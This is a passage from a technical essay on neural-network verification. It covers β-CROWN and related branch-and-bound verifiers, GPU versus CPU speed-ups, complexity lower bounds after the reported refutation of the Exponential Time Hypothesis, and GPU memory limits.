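β-CROWN adds β(x₁ + x₂) to the function, where β is zero or positive. Inside the subproblem this term is never positive, so it can only lower the function there, and a lower bound on the new function is also a lower bound on the old one. The new function is (β − 1)x₁ + (β − 0.5)x₂, and its minimum over the box is

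−|β − 1| − |β − 0.5|.

With β = 0 this gives CROWN's bound of −1.5, and with β = 0.5 it gives the exact minimum, −0.5. A badly chosen β, such as 2, gives −2.5, which is valid but useless because it is looser than CROWN's bound.

In a deeper network, each split neuron has its own β. When the backward pass reaches that neuron's layer, the verifier adds β to the neuron's coefficient if the subproblem assumes a negative input, and subtracts it if the subproblem assumes a positive one. This adds little computation to a pass. The verifier then tunes every β together with the slopes α with gradient steps (Wang and colleagues used 20). Wang and colleagues proved that if the hidden ranges stay fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as an LP solver that accounts for every split.

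The multipliers also deal with subproblems that contain no inputs. Xu and colleagues give an example with two neurons that both receive the same input x, between −1 and 1, and an output f equal to the first neuron minus the second. The output is always zero, so the property f ≥ 0 holds. Splitting both neurons gives four subproblems, two of which are impossible because they require x to be both negative and non-negative. CROWN returns a lower bound of −1 for each of these two, and no neurons remain to split, so the search can never finish. Fast-and-Complete handles such cases by calling an LP solver once 12,000 subproblems are open. β-CROWN needs no LP solver. In the subproblem where the first neuron is inactive and the second is active, the output becomes −x. The first split requires x < 0, so β-CROWN can add βx, and setting β = 1 cancels −x and gives a bound of 0.

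### From LP solvers to bound propagation

Most of the evidence on speed comes from one benchmark, which has three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks. Base has 3,172 ReLU neurons. Wide has the same layers with twice as many filters, for 6,244 neurons, and Deep has more layers and 6,756 neurons. For each property, the verifier has an hour to prove that one particular wrong class cannot score higher than the right one. The benchmark's designers chose each perturbation radius by binary search so that the problem would be neither trivial nor hopeless for BaBSR, a search based on LP solving. This removes problems that every method solves immediately, but it also tunes the benchmark to the weaknesses of one competing method.

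BaBSR solves its LPs with Gurobi, a commercial CPU solver. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) keeps the same LP relaxation but solves it in a way that suits a GPU. The method splits the LP into one piece per layer and gives neighbouring pieces separate copies of the values they share. Each piece is then easy to minimise. For an unstable neuron, the program only has to evaluate the three corners of the triangle that encloses the ReLU, because the minimum always lies at one of them.

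The copies usually differ at first. A multiplier for each neuron penalizes differences between its copies, and the solver adjusts these multipliers step by step to raise the bound. All the heavy arithmetic in these steps consists of passes through the network's own layers. Every setting of the multipliers gives a valid bound, so the solver can stop at any time. By contrast, when Bunel and colleagues gave Gurobi a time limit, its bounds became much worse, with no comparable saving in time.

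They bounded 200 to 300 subproblems at once on one GPU and compared this with Gurobi on one CPU core. On Deep, the average time was 3,007 seconds with Gurobi and 385 seconds with the GPU, and the share of properties that timed out fell from 54% to 6.8%. De Palma and colleagues later repeated the comparison with Gurobi on six CPU cores, and the speed-up on Deep shrank from about 7.8-fold to 3.8-fold. The two papers used different selections of properties, so the extra cores may not explain the whole change.

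Fast-and-Complete replaced the decomposition with α-CROWN, which needs far fewer gradient steps per subproblem. Xu and colleagues used 100 steps for the original problem and at most 10 for each later batch, while the decomposition typically needs hundreds. They ran every method on one core of an Intel i7-7700K, plus a GTX 1080 Ti for methods that could use a GPU. Fast-and-Complete was about 10 times as fast as the best LP-based verifier on Base, 4 times as fast on Wide and 20 times as fast on Deep.

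β-CROWN then added the split constraints. The table gives average times and timeout rates from Wang and colleagues, who took most of the earlier tools' results from those tools' own authors. BaDNB is De Palma and colleagues' complete system, which combines Lagrangian decomposition with a better rule for choosing splits. De Palma and colleagues report that it cut average times by a factor of up to 50 compared with previous verifiers.

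| Verifier | How it bounds subproblems | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | LP solver, CPU | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
| Bunel and colleagues | Lagrangian decomposition, GPU | 808 s (20%) | 506 s (10%) | 266 s (4%) |
| Fast-and-Complete | α-CROWN, GPU | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| BaDNB | Lagrangian decomposition, GPU | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) |
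| β-CROWN | α- and β-CROWN, GPU | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

Wang and colleagues describe β-CROWN as up to 1,000 times faster than LP-based search. Average running times show a smaller gain of about 20-fold on Base, 37-fold on Wide and 480-fold on Deep. But these ratios understate the difference, because the averages appear to count a timeout as one hour, and BaBSR might have needed days for some of the problems on which it timed out.

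The speed-up from one GPU method to the next also has several causes. β-CROWN ran on an RTX 3090, whose peak arithmetic rate is about three times that of the GTX 1080 Ti. The β-CROWN ablation allows a better comparison because every run uses the same card and code. On Base, tuning only α or only β took about 163 seconds on average, while tuning both took 118. So the multipliers account for only a small part of the drop from Fast-and-Complete's 695 seconds. The rest comes from the newer card, a better rule for choosing splits and improved code, but the published figures do not separate their effects.

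### The same algorithm without a GPU

Running the same program on a CPU and a GPU is the cleanest way to measure the hardware's contribution. Wang and colleagues did this for β-CROWN in an appendix, using a 16-core AMD Ryzen 9 5950X and the RTX 3090. The last two columns below are ratios of average times.

| Network | BaBSR, CPU | β-CROWN, one CPU core | β-CROWN, GPU | Gain before adding the GPU | Gain from the GPU |
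|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,368 s | 249 s | 118 s | 9.5× | 2.1× |
| Wide | 2,871 s | 178 s | 78 s | 16× | 2.3× |
| Deep | 2,751 s | 47 s | 5.7 s | 58× | 8.3× |

On all three networks, changing the algorithm gave a larger speed-up than changing the chip. The Deep network gives the most reliable measure of the GPU's effect because no run timed out on either chip. Both chips also averaged 41.12 branches, which confirms that the chip did not change the search. The GPU made this search 8.3 times as fast.

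The GPU gains for Base and Wide look smaller mainly because of timeouts. On Base, three of the 100 properties timed out on the GPU. If each counts as 3,600 seconds, they contribute 108 of the 118 seconds in the average, and a faster chip can reduce that part only by finishing those problems within the hour. Without the timeouts, the average time per solved property on Base is about 110 seconds on one CPU core and 10.5 seconds on the GPU. On Wide, the averages are about 35 and 6.4 seconds. The GPU is therefore roughly five to ten times as fast on the problems it solves. This slightly understates the speed-up, because the GPU averages include a few harder problems that the CPU never finished.

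The GPU's advantage is much larger on long searches. Dividing average branches by average time gives about 32 branches per second on Base for one CPU core and 1,760 for the GPU, a ratio of 56. On Wide, the ratio is 97. Most of the GPU's branches come from problems that ran for the full hour, so these rates mainly describe searches with many open subproblems. Deep needed only 41 branches on average, while the batch size was 1,024, so the GPU ran far below capacity most of the time.

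Going from Base to Wide roughly halved the CPU's rate but lowered the GPU's by only about 15%. This is weak evidence that cost grows more slowly with network size on a GPU, because Base was probably too small to use the GPU fully.

Comparing a whole GPU with one CPU core favors the GPU. But giving β-CROWN all 16 cores raised its rate by only about half, and Wang and colleagues suspect that PyTorch, the software library they used, was responsible. The chips' peak arithmetic rates suggest what a better CPU program might achieve. In single precision, the RTX 3090 can perform at most about 36 trillion operations per second, and the Ryzen's 16 cores about 1.7 trillion at their base clock speed, so the GPU's theoretical advantage is about 20-fold. On long searches, the measured advantage over 16 cores was 38-fold on Base and 63-fold on Wide. The excess over 20-fold is probably due to the program's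 poor use of the CPU, although real programs on both chips run well below their peaks.

The 58-fold gain on Deep before adding the GPU is harder to interpret. It comes mostly from replacing exact LP solves with approximate bounds that take a few passes through the network. But the BaBSR times come from another machine, and β-CROWN also used a better rule for choosing splits. That rule mattered little on Deep, where β-CROWN with BaBSR's rule still averaged 6.1 seconds on the GPU. Also, 39% of BaBSR's runs on Deep hit the time limit. Without the limit, its average time would have been higher and the gain larger.

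Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with Fast-and-Complete. On one CPU core, it was still much faster than BaBSR and competitive with an LP-based search that used a trained neural network to choose splits. Adding a GPU produced another large speed-up, which was bigger on the Wide and Deep networks than on Base.

Other comparisons change the algorithm and the chip together. In one test from Wang and colleagues, α-CROWN proved 21.5% of the images for a CIFAR-10 network, averaging 5.5 seconds per image. An LP solver given the same ranges for the hidden neurons also proved 21.5%, so α-CROWN's approximate bounds lost no proofs, but the solver averaged 977 seconds per image. Only α-CROWN ran on the GPU, so we cannot tell how much of the 178-fold difference came from the GPU and how much from the new method.

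GPUs also indirectly influence which algorithms researchers choose to write, and timings can't isolate that effect. In principle, someone could have written β-CROWN for a CPU years earlier, but benchmarks can't show whether anyone would have done so without GPUs.

### Why more subproblems per second is not the same speed-up

A verifier can bound subproblems much faster than another and still take longer to finish a proof. De Palma and colleagues showed this by running the same search with three bounding methods. The first solved LPs with Gurobi on six CPU cores. The second used Lagrangian decomposition on a Titan Xp GPU. The third used the same GPU but computed only quick one-pass bounds, using CROWN and a similar method and keeping the better result. The rates below are the average number of subproblems divided by the average time.

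| Network | Bounding method | Average subproblems | Subproblems per second | Average time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | LP, CPU | 7,014 | 5.2 | 1,352 s | 25% |
| Base | Decomposition, GPU | 166,478 | 206 | 809 s | 20% |
| Base | One-pass bounds, GPU | 725,628 | 300 | 2,418 s | 66% |
| Deep | LP, CPU | 848 | 1.1 | 783 s | 7% |
| Deep | Decomposition, GPU | 18,140 | 88 | 207 s | 3% |
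| Deep | One-pass bounds, GPU | 382,353 | 186 | 2,055 s | 53% |

On Deep, the one-pass method handled about 170 times as many subproblems per second as the LP solver but took more than twice as long on average, because its bounds were so loose that the search had to keep splitting. The decomposition was about 80 times as fast per subproblem but less than four times as fast overall. Timeouts exaggerate the contrast, because a faster program examines more subproblems in the hour before it times out, but they can't explain why the one-pass method failed on 53% of the properties and the LP solver on only 7%.

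Part of the decomposition's advantage over one-pass bounds is that it can reuse earlier work, which one-pass methods can't. When branch and bound splits a subproblem, the decomposition starts each child from its parent's multipliers, so a few more steps improve an already good bound.

Xu and colleagues reached the same conclusion with an ablation. Their GPU search was 4% to 11% slower than BaBSR when it used batches without tuned slopes, and 2 to 10 times as fast when it used tuned slopes but handled only one split at a time. With both, it was 4.5 to 44 times as fast, so batches helped only once the bounds were tight enough.

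Batching can waste effort even when the bounds are equally tight. A search starts with one subproblem, and if every split leaves both children open, it takes ten rounds of splitting to produce 1,024. A search that ends sooner never fills a batch of that size. A larger GPU also cannot reduce the number of rounds below the depth of the search tree, unless the verifier splits several neurons at once.

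Fast-and-Complete can do that, splitting one subproblem through several levels in a single step. This fills the GPU sooner but creates subproblems that a step-by-step search would skip. In the opening example, the half with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 was proved without splitting h₂, so splitting both neurons at once would give four final subproblems instead of three. The difference can be much larger in a deeper tree, where splitting ten neurons at once gives 1,024 subproblems even if a step-by-step search would have finished after twenty.

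If the property is true and each subproblem is split on only one neuron at a time, the order of the search matters less, because every subproblem without a positive bound has to be split eventually, whether alone or in a batch of thousands. As long as the choice of neuron depends only on the subproblem, batched and sequential searches build the same tree, as the identical branch counts on Deep illustrate.

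A false property is different, because the search can stop at the first counterexample. Suppose a sequential search would find one in the tenth subproblem. A GPU that bounds 1,000 subproblems in one pass, including those ten, also finds it, but the other 990 results are unused. If that pass takes as long as a single subproblem does on the CPU, the GPU processes subproblems 1,000 times faster but finds the counterexample only ten times faster.

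### Splitting the input region

A verifier can cut the input box in two instead of splitting a neuron. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks and many controllers for physical systems. Each piece is a smaller box, so CROWN can bound it without β. Shrinking the box can also narrow the ranges of all the neurons at once, while a neuron split fixes the behaviour of only one.

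This method also solves the opening example. Cutting at x₁ = 0 gives a lower bound of 7/6 on the half where x₁ is negative, which proves that half. The other half has a bound of −1/6. Cutting it again at x₁ = 0.5 gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.1, which completes the proof with three boxes. The proof worked because the narrower ranges let CROWN's lines fit more closely, even though neither neuron ever became stable.

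Input splitting is hard to use on networks with many inputs. Halving every side of a five-dimensional box gives 32 smaller boxes, but doing the same for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, would give a 925-digit number of boxes. A verifier does not have to cut every input, but each cut on an image narrows the range of only one colour value out of thousands, so it barely tightens the bound. De Palma and colleagues note that earlier work found input splitting ineffective on large convolutional networks.

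When the network has few inputs, the boxes batch well on a GPU because they all pass through the same network and differ only in their limits. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach beyond neural networks to general nonlinear optimisation problems with continuous variables in a finite box. Its solver writes the objective and all the constraints as one computation graph, bounds every output by linear bound propagation, and processes thousands of boxes at a time.

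In general optimisation, the best point must also satisfy the constraints, so a bound on a single function is not enough. GEAR handles constraints with multipliers, much as β-CROWN handles splits. Suppose the task is to minimise x between 0 and 1, subject to x ≥ 0.5. Ignoring the constraint gives a lower bound of 0, and cutting the box does not improve the bound on any piece that contains 0. Adding λ(0.5 − x), which is never positive where the constraint holds, gives x + λ(0.5 − x). With λ = 1 this equals 0.5 everywhere, which is the exact minimum.

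Zhou and colleagues tested GEAR on 505 standard problems with a limit of 180 seconds each. It solved 421, more than any of the six established solvers they compared it with. Gurobi came second with 401. GEAR solved 38 problems that Gurobi did not, and Gurobi solved 18 that GEAR did not. Only GEAR solved 16 of the problems, all of which contain exponential, logarithmic or trigonometric terms, which are often difficult for traditional solvers.

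These counts show that the approach can compete with mature commercial software, but not how much the GPU contributes, because GEAR differs from the other solvers in both hardware and method. GEAR can also waste work in a way that a verifier doesn't. A verifier discards a subproblem when its bound passes zero, which is a fixed threshold, but an optimiser's threshold is the best solution found so far, which improves during the search. If one subproblem in a large batch yields a much better solution, the GPU may already have processed others that a sequential solver would have skipped.

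Like the GPU verifiers, GEAR uses a looser bound on each box than a full LP relaxation would give so that it can bound many boxes at once. Zhou and colleagues find that this is worthwhile on highly nonlinear problems with a low or moderate number of variables, but not on large structured models.

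## In theory, how much larger a network does a faster machine allow?

A verifier that runs s times as fast can do s times as much work in the same time. How much larger a network this allows depends on how the work grows with the network's size.

### When the cost is a power of the size

Suppose the time for a calculation grows as n^k, where n is the width of the network. If the old machine could just finish a network of width n, the new one can finish a width m for which m^k = s·n^k, so

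m = n × s^(1/k).

A full CROWN pass on a network with L layers of n neurons each takes about L²·n³ operations. Because this count grows as the cube of the width, a machine 1,000 times faster can handle a network 10 times as wide in the same time. If only the depth increases, the network can be about 32 times as deep, because the count grows as the square of the depth. If width and depth grow together, the count grows as the fifth power, and each can increase only about fourfold. These factors are the same whatever the size of the original network.

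The same gain can look larger when network size is measured by number of weights rather than by width. A network 10 times as wide has about 100 times as many weights.

### When the number of subproblems is exponential

The search space of branch and bound, by contrast, grows exponentially with the number of activation neurons, as Shmuel and Katz note in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026). A simple model of the number of subproblems is 2^(cU), where U is the number of unstable neurons and c lies between 0 and 1.

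If c were 1, the verifier would have to try both states of every unstable neuron. Real searches usually do better because a good bound can settle a subproblem early. Tighter ranges can also show that some neurons are stable within a subproblem, and *Learning to Split* points out that the verifier never needs to split those neurons. As an illustration, if c were 0.05, the number of subproblems would double with every 20 additional unstable neurons, but no single c fits all networks.

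If the old machine could handle U unstable neurons, the new one can handle V, where 2^(cV) = s·2^(cU). Taking logarithms gives

V = U + log₂(s)/c.

So the speed-up adds neurons instead of multiplying them. Since log₂(1,000) is just under 10, a thousandfold speed-up pays for about 10 more levels of splitting. That means 10 more unstable neurons if c is 1, and about 200 if c is 0.05. An extra 200 neurons doubles the size of a problem that had 200, but it adds only 2% to one that had 10,000. (The true gain is slightly smaller, because each subproblem also takes longer to bound in a larger network.)

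At β-CROWN's measured rates on the Base network, one CPU core gets through about 115,000 branches in an hour and the GPU about 6.3 million. At c = 0.05, that is enough for 336 and 452 unstable neurons, respectively. If a better algorithm lowered c to 0.04, the GPU could handle 565. This modest change in the algorithm would add 113 neurons, almost as many as the 116 gained by switching from the CPU core to the GPU. The algorithm's gain would also grow with the number of branches, because it multiplies the solvable number of neurons by 1.25, while the GPU always adds 116.

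### Splitting the input region

A verifier that cuts each of d input ranges into k equal parts has k^d boxes to bound. For fixed d, a machine s times faster can therefore handle s^(1/d) times as many parts per input in the same time. A thousandfold speed-up allows about four times as many parts per input for a network with five inputs, and 0.2% more for a network that takes CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 inputs.

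If a verifier cuts each input's range into a fixed number of pieces, k, a machine s times faster can handle log(s)/log(k) more inputs in the same time. A thousandfold speed-up adds about 10 inputs if the verifier halves each range, and 3 if it cuts each range into ten. A real verifier cuts boxes only where necessary, so these figures describe the worst case for a uniform grid.

| How the cost grows | 10× faster | 1,000× faster | 1,000,000× faster |
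|---|---|---|---|
| n² (interval pass, by width) | 3.2 times as wide | 32 times as wide | 1,000 times as wide |
| n³ (full CROWN pass, by width) | 2.2 times as wide | 10 times as wide | 100 times as wide |
| 2^(0.05U) (neuron splits, illustrative c) | 66 more neurons | 199 more neurons | 399 more neurons |
| 2^U (neuron splits, no pruning) | 3 more neurons | 10 more neurons | 20 more neurons |
| 2^d (every input halved) | 3 more inputs | 10 more inputs | 20 more inputs |

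### Adding more processors

Even if the number of GPUs grows as a fixed power of network size, verification cannot finish in polynomial time when the total work, W, grows faster than every such power. In time t, p GPUs can do at most p·t units of work, so W units take at least W/p. If p and t were both bounded by fixed powers of network size, p·t would be too, and it would be less than W for large enough networks.

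Suppose a verifier must solve 2^(0.05U) subproblems, where U is the number of unstable neurons, and runs on U³ processors. At U = 1,000, a billion processors share about 10^15 subproblems, or roughly a million each. At U = 2,000, eight billion processors share about 10^30, or more than 10^20 each. Doubling the number of unstable neurons therefore makes the run more than 10^14 times as long, even with eight times as many processors.

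A single GPU helps even less, because its number of arithmetic units doesn't grow with the network. Increasing the number of processors exponentially with network size could keep verification time short, but electricity use would then grow exponentially too.

### Amdahl's law

The formulas so far assume that the whole program becomes s times faster. A GPU may accelerate only the bounding, while a CPU still manages the list of subproblems and some of the other steps. If the accelerated part took a fraction p of the original time, Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up as

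1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If bounding takes 95% of the running time and the GPU does it 100 times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.05 + 0.0095), or about 17. Even an infinitely fast GPU could not raise it above 20. At c = 0.05, a seventeenfold speed-up allows about 81 more unstable neurons, compared with 133 for a full hundredfold speed-up.

The fraction p can itself change with network size. Suppose that at some width a CPU program takes 10 seconds, 9 for bounding and 1 for everything else, and that bounding time grows as n³ and the rest as n². Doubling the width raises the CPU time to 72 + 4 = 76 seconds. If a GPU makes bounding 100 times as fast, the two runs take 1.09 and 4.72 seconds. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the time by 7.6 on the CPU but only by about 4.3 with the GPU. The growth rates still converge, because at large enough widths bounding dominates both programs and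 each doubling multiplies both times by about eight.

### An idle GPU and a time limit can also mislead

Networks too small to fill the GPU have a similar effect. In the invented example below, the CPU's time grows as the cube of the network's width. The GPU fills at a width of 1,000 and is 50 times as fast as the CPU from then on, but every pass takes at least a millisecond.

| Width | CPU time | GPU time | Speed-up |
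|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.8 ms | 1 ms | 0.8× |
| 500 | 6.3 ms | 1 ms | 6.3× |
| 1,000 | 50 ms | 1 ms | 50× |
| 2,000 | 400 ms | 8 ms | 50× |
| 4,000 | 3,200 ms | 64 ms | 50× |

Once the GPU is full, its time grows as the cube of the width, as the CPU's does. Measurements that stopped at a width of 1,000 would miss this growth and suggest that the GPU's time does not depend on width. Fitting a single power law to all five rows also understates the growth, giving an exponent of 1.5 for the GPU and 3 for the CPU. While the speed-up in the last column is still rising with size, the GPU may simply be filling up.

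Counting the problems solved within a fixed time limit can also mislead, because the same speed-up at the same growth rate can add many solved problems or few, depending on the problem sizes in the benchmark. With c = 0.05 again, a tenfold speed-up might raise the largest solvable problem from 400 unstable neurons to 466. If a benchmark has 100 problems spread evenly between 350 and 470 unstable neurons, the number solved rises from 42 to 97. If the problems are spread evenly between 0 and 4,000, it rises from 10 to 12.

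Many benchmarks probably resemble the first case more than the second, because designers often leave out problems that are trivial or hopeless, as they did for Base, Wide and Deep.

### What the refuted hypothesis supported

The model 2^(cU) assumes exponential growth. Until October 2026, a standard argument that some networks require it relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on n variables. The network that Katz and colleagues build from a formula has one ReLU per clause and a few per variable, and a standard technique called sparsification allows the argument to consider only formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to n. A verifier whose exponent grew more slowly than the number of ReLUs would therefore have contradicted the hypothesis. In the model, this meant that no algorithm could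 reduce c below some fixed positive value on the worst networks.

The premise of that argument has been refuted. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), according to Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity. OpenAI's paper also refutes the stronger version of the hypothesis, which concerned formulas with longer clauses. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes the hypothesis with a proof formalised in Lean, and attributes the core algorithm to an internal Claude model working without human input. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported that a simpler refutation had appeared.

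The new exponent falls below n slowly. If logarithms are base 2 and the hidden constant is 1 (the real constant could be larger), the exponent equals n at 65,536 variables and is about 3% below n at a million.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose falling back on an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of Stearns and Hunt from 1990. They prove that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. A 3-SAT algorithm with an exponent of n^0.99 would violate the hypothesis, but one with an exponent of n/log n would not, and the new algorithms do not. They also show how to transfer the hypothesis to other problems. If the hypothesis is true, their result applied to the ReLU construction means that no verifier can have an exponent of N^0.99 on every network with N ReLUs.

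So c may shrink as networks grow, but under this hypothesis it cannot shrink as fast as any fixed power of the size. This makes little difference to how much larger a network a faster machine can handle. If the exponent were U/log₂U, a thousandfold speed-up would add about 117 unstable neurons at U = 1,000 and about 214 at U = 1,000,000. Even if the exponent were √U, which the hypothesis forbids, the same speed-up would add only 2% more neurons at U = 1,000,000.

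Verification remains NP-complete, because the proof by Katz and colleagues did not use the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new 3-SAT algorithm also does not lead to a subexponential verifier. A problem can benefit from the algorithm only if it can be translated into 3-SAT with the number of variables roughly proportional to the problem's size. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives an example of how easily this fails. Requiring a solution on an n-node graph to be connected takes about n log n variables in the natural encoding, and the extra logarithmic factor is enough to cancel the saving.

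Translating a neural network directly into 3-SAT does much worse. 3-SAT has only true/false variables, so the translation must encode each neuron's weighted sum in binary arithmetic, with new variables for the partial sums. Even at one variable per weight, an ACAS Xu network would need about 13,000 variables. The network has only 300 ReLUs, so trying all 2^300 activation patterns would take far less time than solving the translated problem. A better translation for ReLU networks might exist, but the refutations don't include one.

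### Lower bounds that depend on the input dimension

When a network has few inputs, a verifier doesn't have to check all 2^N activation patterns, because many of them can't occur. Each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches on or off at a flat boundary in the input space, which is a point if there is one input and a line if there are two. A hundred lines cut a plane into at most 5,051 pieces, so a hundred first-layer ReLUs with two inputs produce at most 5,051 patterns instead of 2^100. Within each piece the first layer is linear, so the next layer's boundaries are flat there too and cut the piece further. Once every layer is linear within a piece, an LP solver can check the property there.

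Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) analyse this method in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. With d inputs and h hidden layers of width n, it takes about n^(hd) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network's description. For fixed depth and input dimension, that is polynomial in the width. The method is still impractical for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Counting the pieces as above gives a limit of about 10^38, which is much lower than 2^300 (about 10^90) but far beyond any computer. The exponent hd is 30, so a thousandfold speed-up would allow layers only about 1.26 times as wide.

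Froese and colleagues show that a better algorithm is unlikely to remove d from the exponent. They do this by turning a graph problem into a network with one hidden layer. Each node in the graph has one of k colours, and the problem is to decide whether the graph contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The network has k inputs, one per colour, and each input represents the choice of a node of that colour.

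To check pairs of choices without adding inputs, Froese and colleagues give each node a number, chosen so that every pair of nodes has a different sum. With the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, only 2 and 4 add up to 6. A neuron can then detect an edge from the sum of two inputs. The network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the required nodes exist, and at least 1 lower if they don't. For three colours, the maximum is 6 in the first case and at most 5 in the second.

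This reduction supports two conclusions, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis affects only the second. The first is that no algorithm's running time can be a function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the network size, unless a standard conjecture of parameterized complexity (similar in role to P ≠ NP) is false. The hypothesis implied that conjecture, but the conjecture can hold without it and is still open. The second is that the exponent of the network size must grow in proportion to d, which would make the piece-by-piece method essentially optimal for a fixed number of layers. That bound relied on the hypothesis and is no longer supported, nor is the matching bound for networks whose depth grows while d stays fixed.

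The bound could still hold without that support, and nobody has derived a faster low-dimensional verifier from the new algorithms. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes a possible replacement for the failed hypothesis, proposed by Szeider. It concerns finding a fully connected set of k nodes, one from each row of a k-by-k grid. The obvious algorithm tries all k^k choices, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than k log k. If true, it would restore the old bound for the graph problem, and therefore for verification. But the hypothesis is only weeks old, so it has had far less scrutiny than the one that failed.

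### Lower bounds on the search tree

Some lower bounds need no hypothesis because they apply to one method rather than to every possible algorithm. Dey, Dubey and Molinaro proved several for integer programs, which are optimisation problems whose variables must be whole numbers, in *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2021). The solver splits a problem in two by choosing a weighted sum of the variables, with whole-number weights, and requiring it to be at most b in one branch and at least b + 1 in the other.

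Their basic example starts with an n-dimensional cube whose coordinates run from 0 to 1, and slices off every corner halfway along its edges. The corners were the only points with whole-number coordinates, so no such points remain, and the solver has to prove this. Every corner of the original cube satisfies the splitting constraints of some leaf (a final subproblem in the tree). If two corners satisfied the constraints of the same leaf, so would their midpoint. But that midpoint remains after the slicing, so the leaf would not be empty and the proof would be unfinished. At most one corner can therefore satisfy each leaf's constraints, and since the cube has 2^n corners, the tree needs at least 2^n leaves.

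Dey and colleagues also proved exponential bounds for packing, set-cover and travelling-salesman problems. For the sliced cube, the exponential bound still holds with high probability when they add small random noise to the constraints.

These theorems do not directly cover the trees that verifiers build. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes trees that split on one ReLU at a time. This is a more restricted kind of split, which should only make trees larger, but the theorems concern different problems. Slicing 2^n corners takes 2^n constraints. A network with one neuron per constraint would be exponentially large, so 2^n leaves would be at most proportional to its size. The packing and set-cover examples also use exponentially many constraints.

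Older examples by Jeroslow and Chvátal, which Dey and colleagues discuss, are closer to verification because they concern solvers that split on one variable at a time. Jeroslow's idea is that an odd number of yes/no choices can never come out exactly half yes, and it carries over to a small ReLU network. Take an odd number n of inputs, at least three, each between −1 and 1, and let

f = n − |x₁| − … − |xₙ| + |x₁ + … + xₙ|.

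Since |z| equals 2·max(0, z) − z, computing f needs one hidden layer with n + 1 unstable neurons. If every input is 1 or −1, the first part of f is zero, but an odd number of such values cannot sum to zero, so f is at least 1. Moving inputs inwards to bring the sum closer to zero raises the first part by at least as much as it lowers the last part. The minimum is therefore 1, and the property f > 0 holds.

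A verifier that relaxes each neuron separately has great trouble proving it. For an unsplit input, the upper line replaces |xᵢ| with the constant 1. The bound then stays at 0 as long as the unsplit inputs can cancel out those already fixed as positive or negative. It becomes positive only when more than half of all n inputs have been fixed to the same sign. Splitting on the neuron for the sum doesn't help, because both sides still allow a sum of zero. Recomputing the ranges doesn't help either, because each unsplit input can still reach both −1 and 1.

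The search is like a best-of-n match that ends once one side has won a majority. The number of leaves is the number of ways the match can go, which is the binomial coefficient "n + 1 choose (n + 1)/2". For 21 inputs that is 705,432, and for 31 it is 601,080,390. Ten more neurons multiply the count by 852, so c is close to 1 here, and a machine a thousand times faster can handle about ten more neurons in the same time. The bound also applies to β-CROWN, because even its best multipliers only match an LP solver with the same relaxation.

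An integer-programming solver can instead represent each neuron's state as a 0 or a 1 and split on whether more than half of the n input neurons are active. The LP bound is then 1 on both sides, so the proof needs two subproblems instead of 601 million. The exponential growth comes from splitting one neuron at a time and relaxing each neuron separately, and tools that combine neurons can avoid it on this network.

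Worst cases like this one don't show how the tree grows for a trained network. Dey and colleagues cite their earlier result that, for certain classes of random integer programs, even splitting on one variable at a time gives a tree of polynomial size with good probability.

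## Where does GPU memory stop the verifier?

The estimates so far assume that the network and a batch of subproblems fit in the GPU's memory. If they don't, the program stops with an out-of-memory error. GPUs have much less memory than CPU machines of the same price. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues offered machines that cost the same to rent. The CPU machine had 256 GB of memory, and the larger of the two GPUs had 24 GB.

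### What has to fit

A network of L dense layers with n neurons each has about L·n² weights. Every subproblem uses the same weights, so the GPU needs only one copy, however large the batch is.

The coefficients take up more memory as the batch grows. For a layer of n neurons, CROWN's backward pass stores a row of n coefficients for each quantity it bounds. To prove that an image keeps its label among ten classes, the verifier bounds nine output quantities, one for each wrong class. With S output quantities and a batch of B subproblems, the coefficient matrix holds S·B·n numbers. Bounding a hidden layer's neurons takes far more memory, because each of the n neurons needs its own row, for a total of B·n² numbers.

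α-CROWN also stores its tunable slopes. A neuron can have a different slope for every bound, so the slopes for the output come to L·S·B·n numbers. If the verifier tunes the hidden ranges too, each hidden neuron has its own slope for every neuron in the layers before it, and the total is about B·L²·n²/2.

The table applies these formulas to a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons and nine output properties, at four bytes per number. It counts only lower bounds. Adding upper bounds doubles every row except the weights.

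| Stored data | Numbers stored | One subproblem | 1,000 subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | L·n² | 40 MB | 40 MB |
| Coefficients for the output | S·B·n | 36 KB | 36 MB |
| Slopes for the output | L·S·B·n | 360 KB | 360 MB |
| Coefficients for one hidden layer's ranges | B·n² | 4 MB | 4 GB |
| Slopes for all hidden ranges | B·L²·n²/2 | 180 MB | 180 GB |

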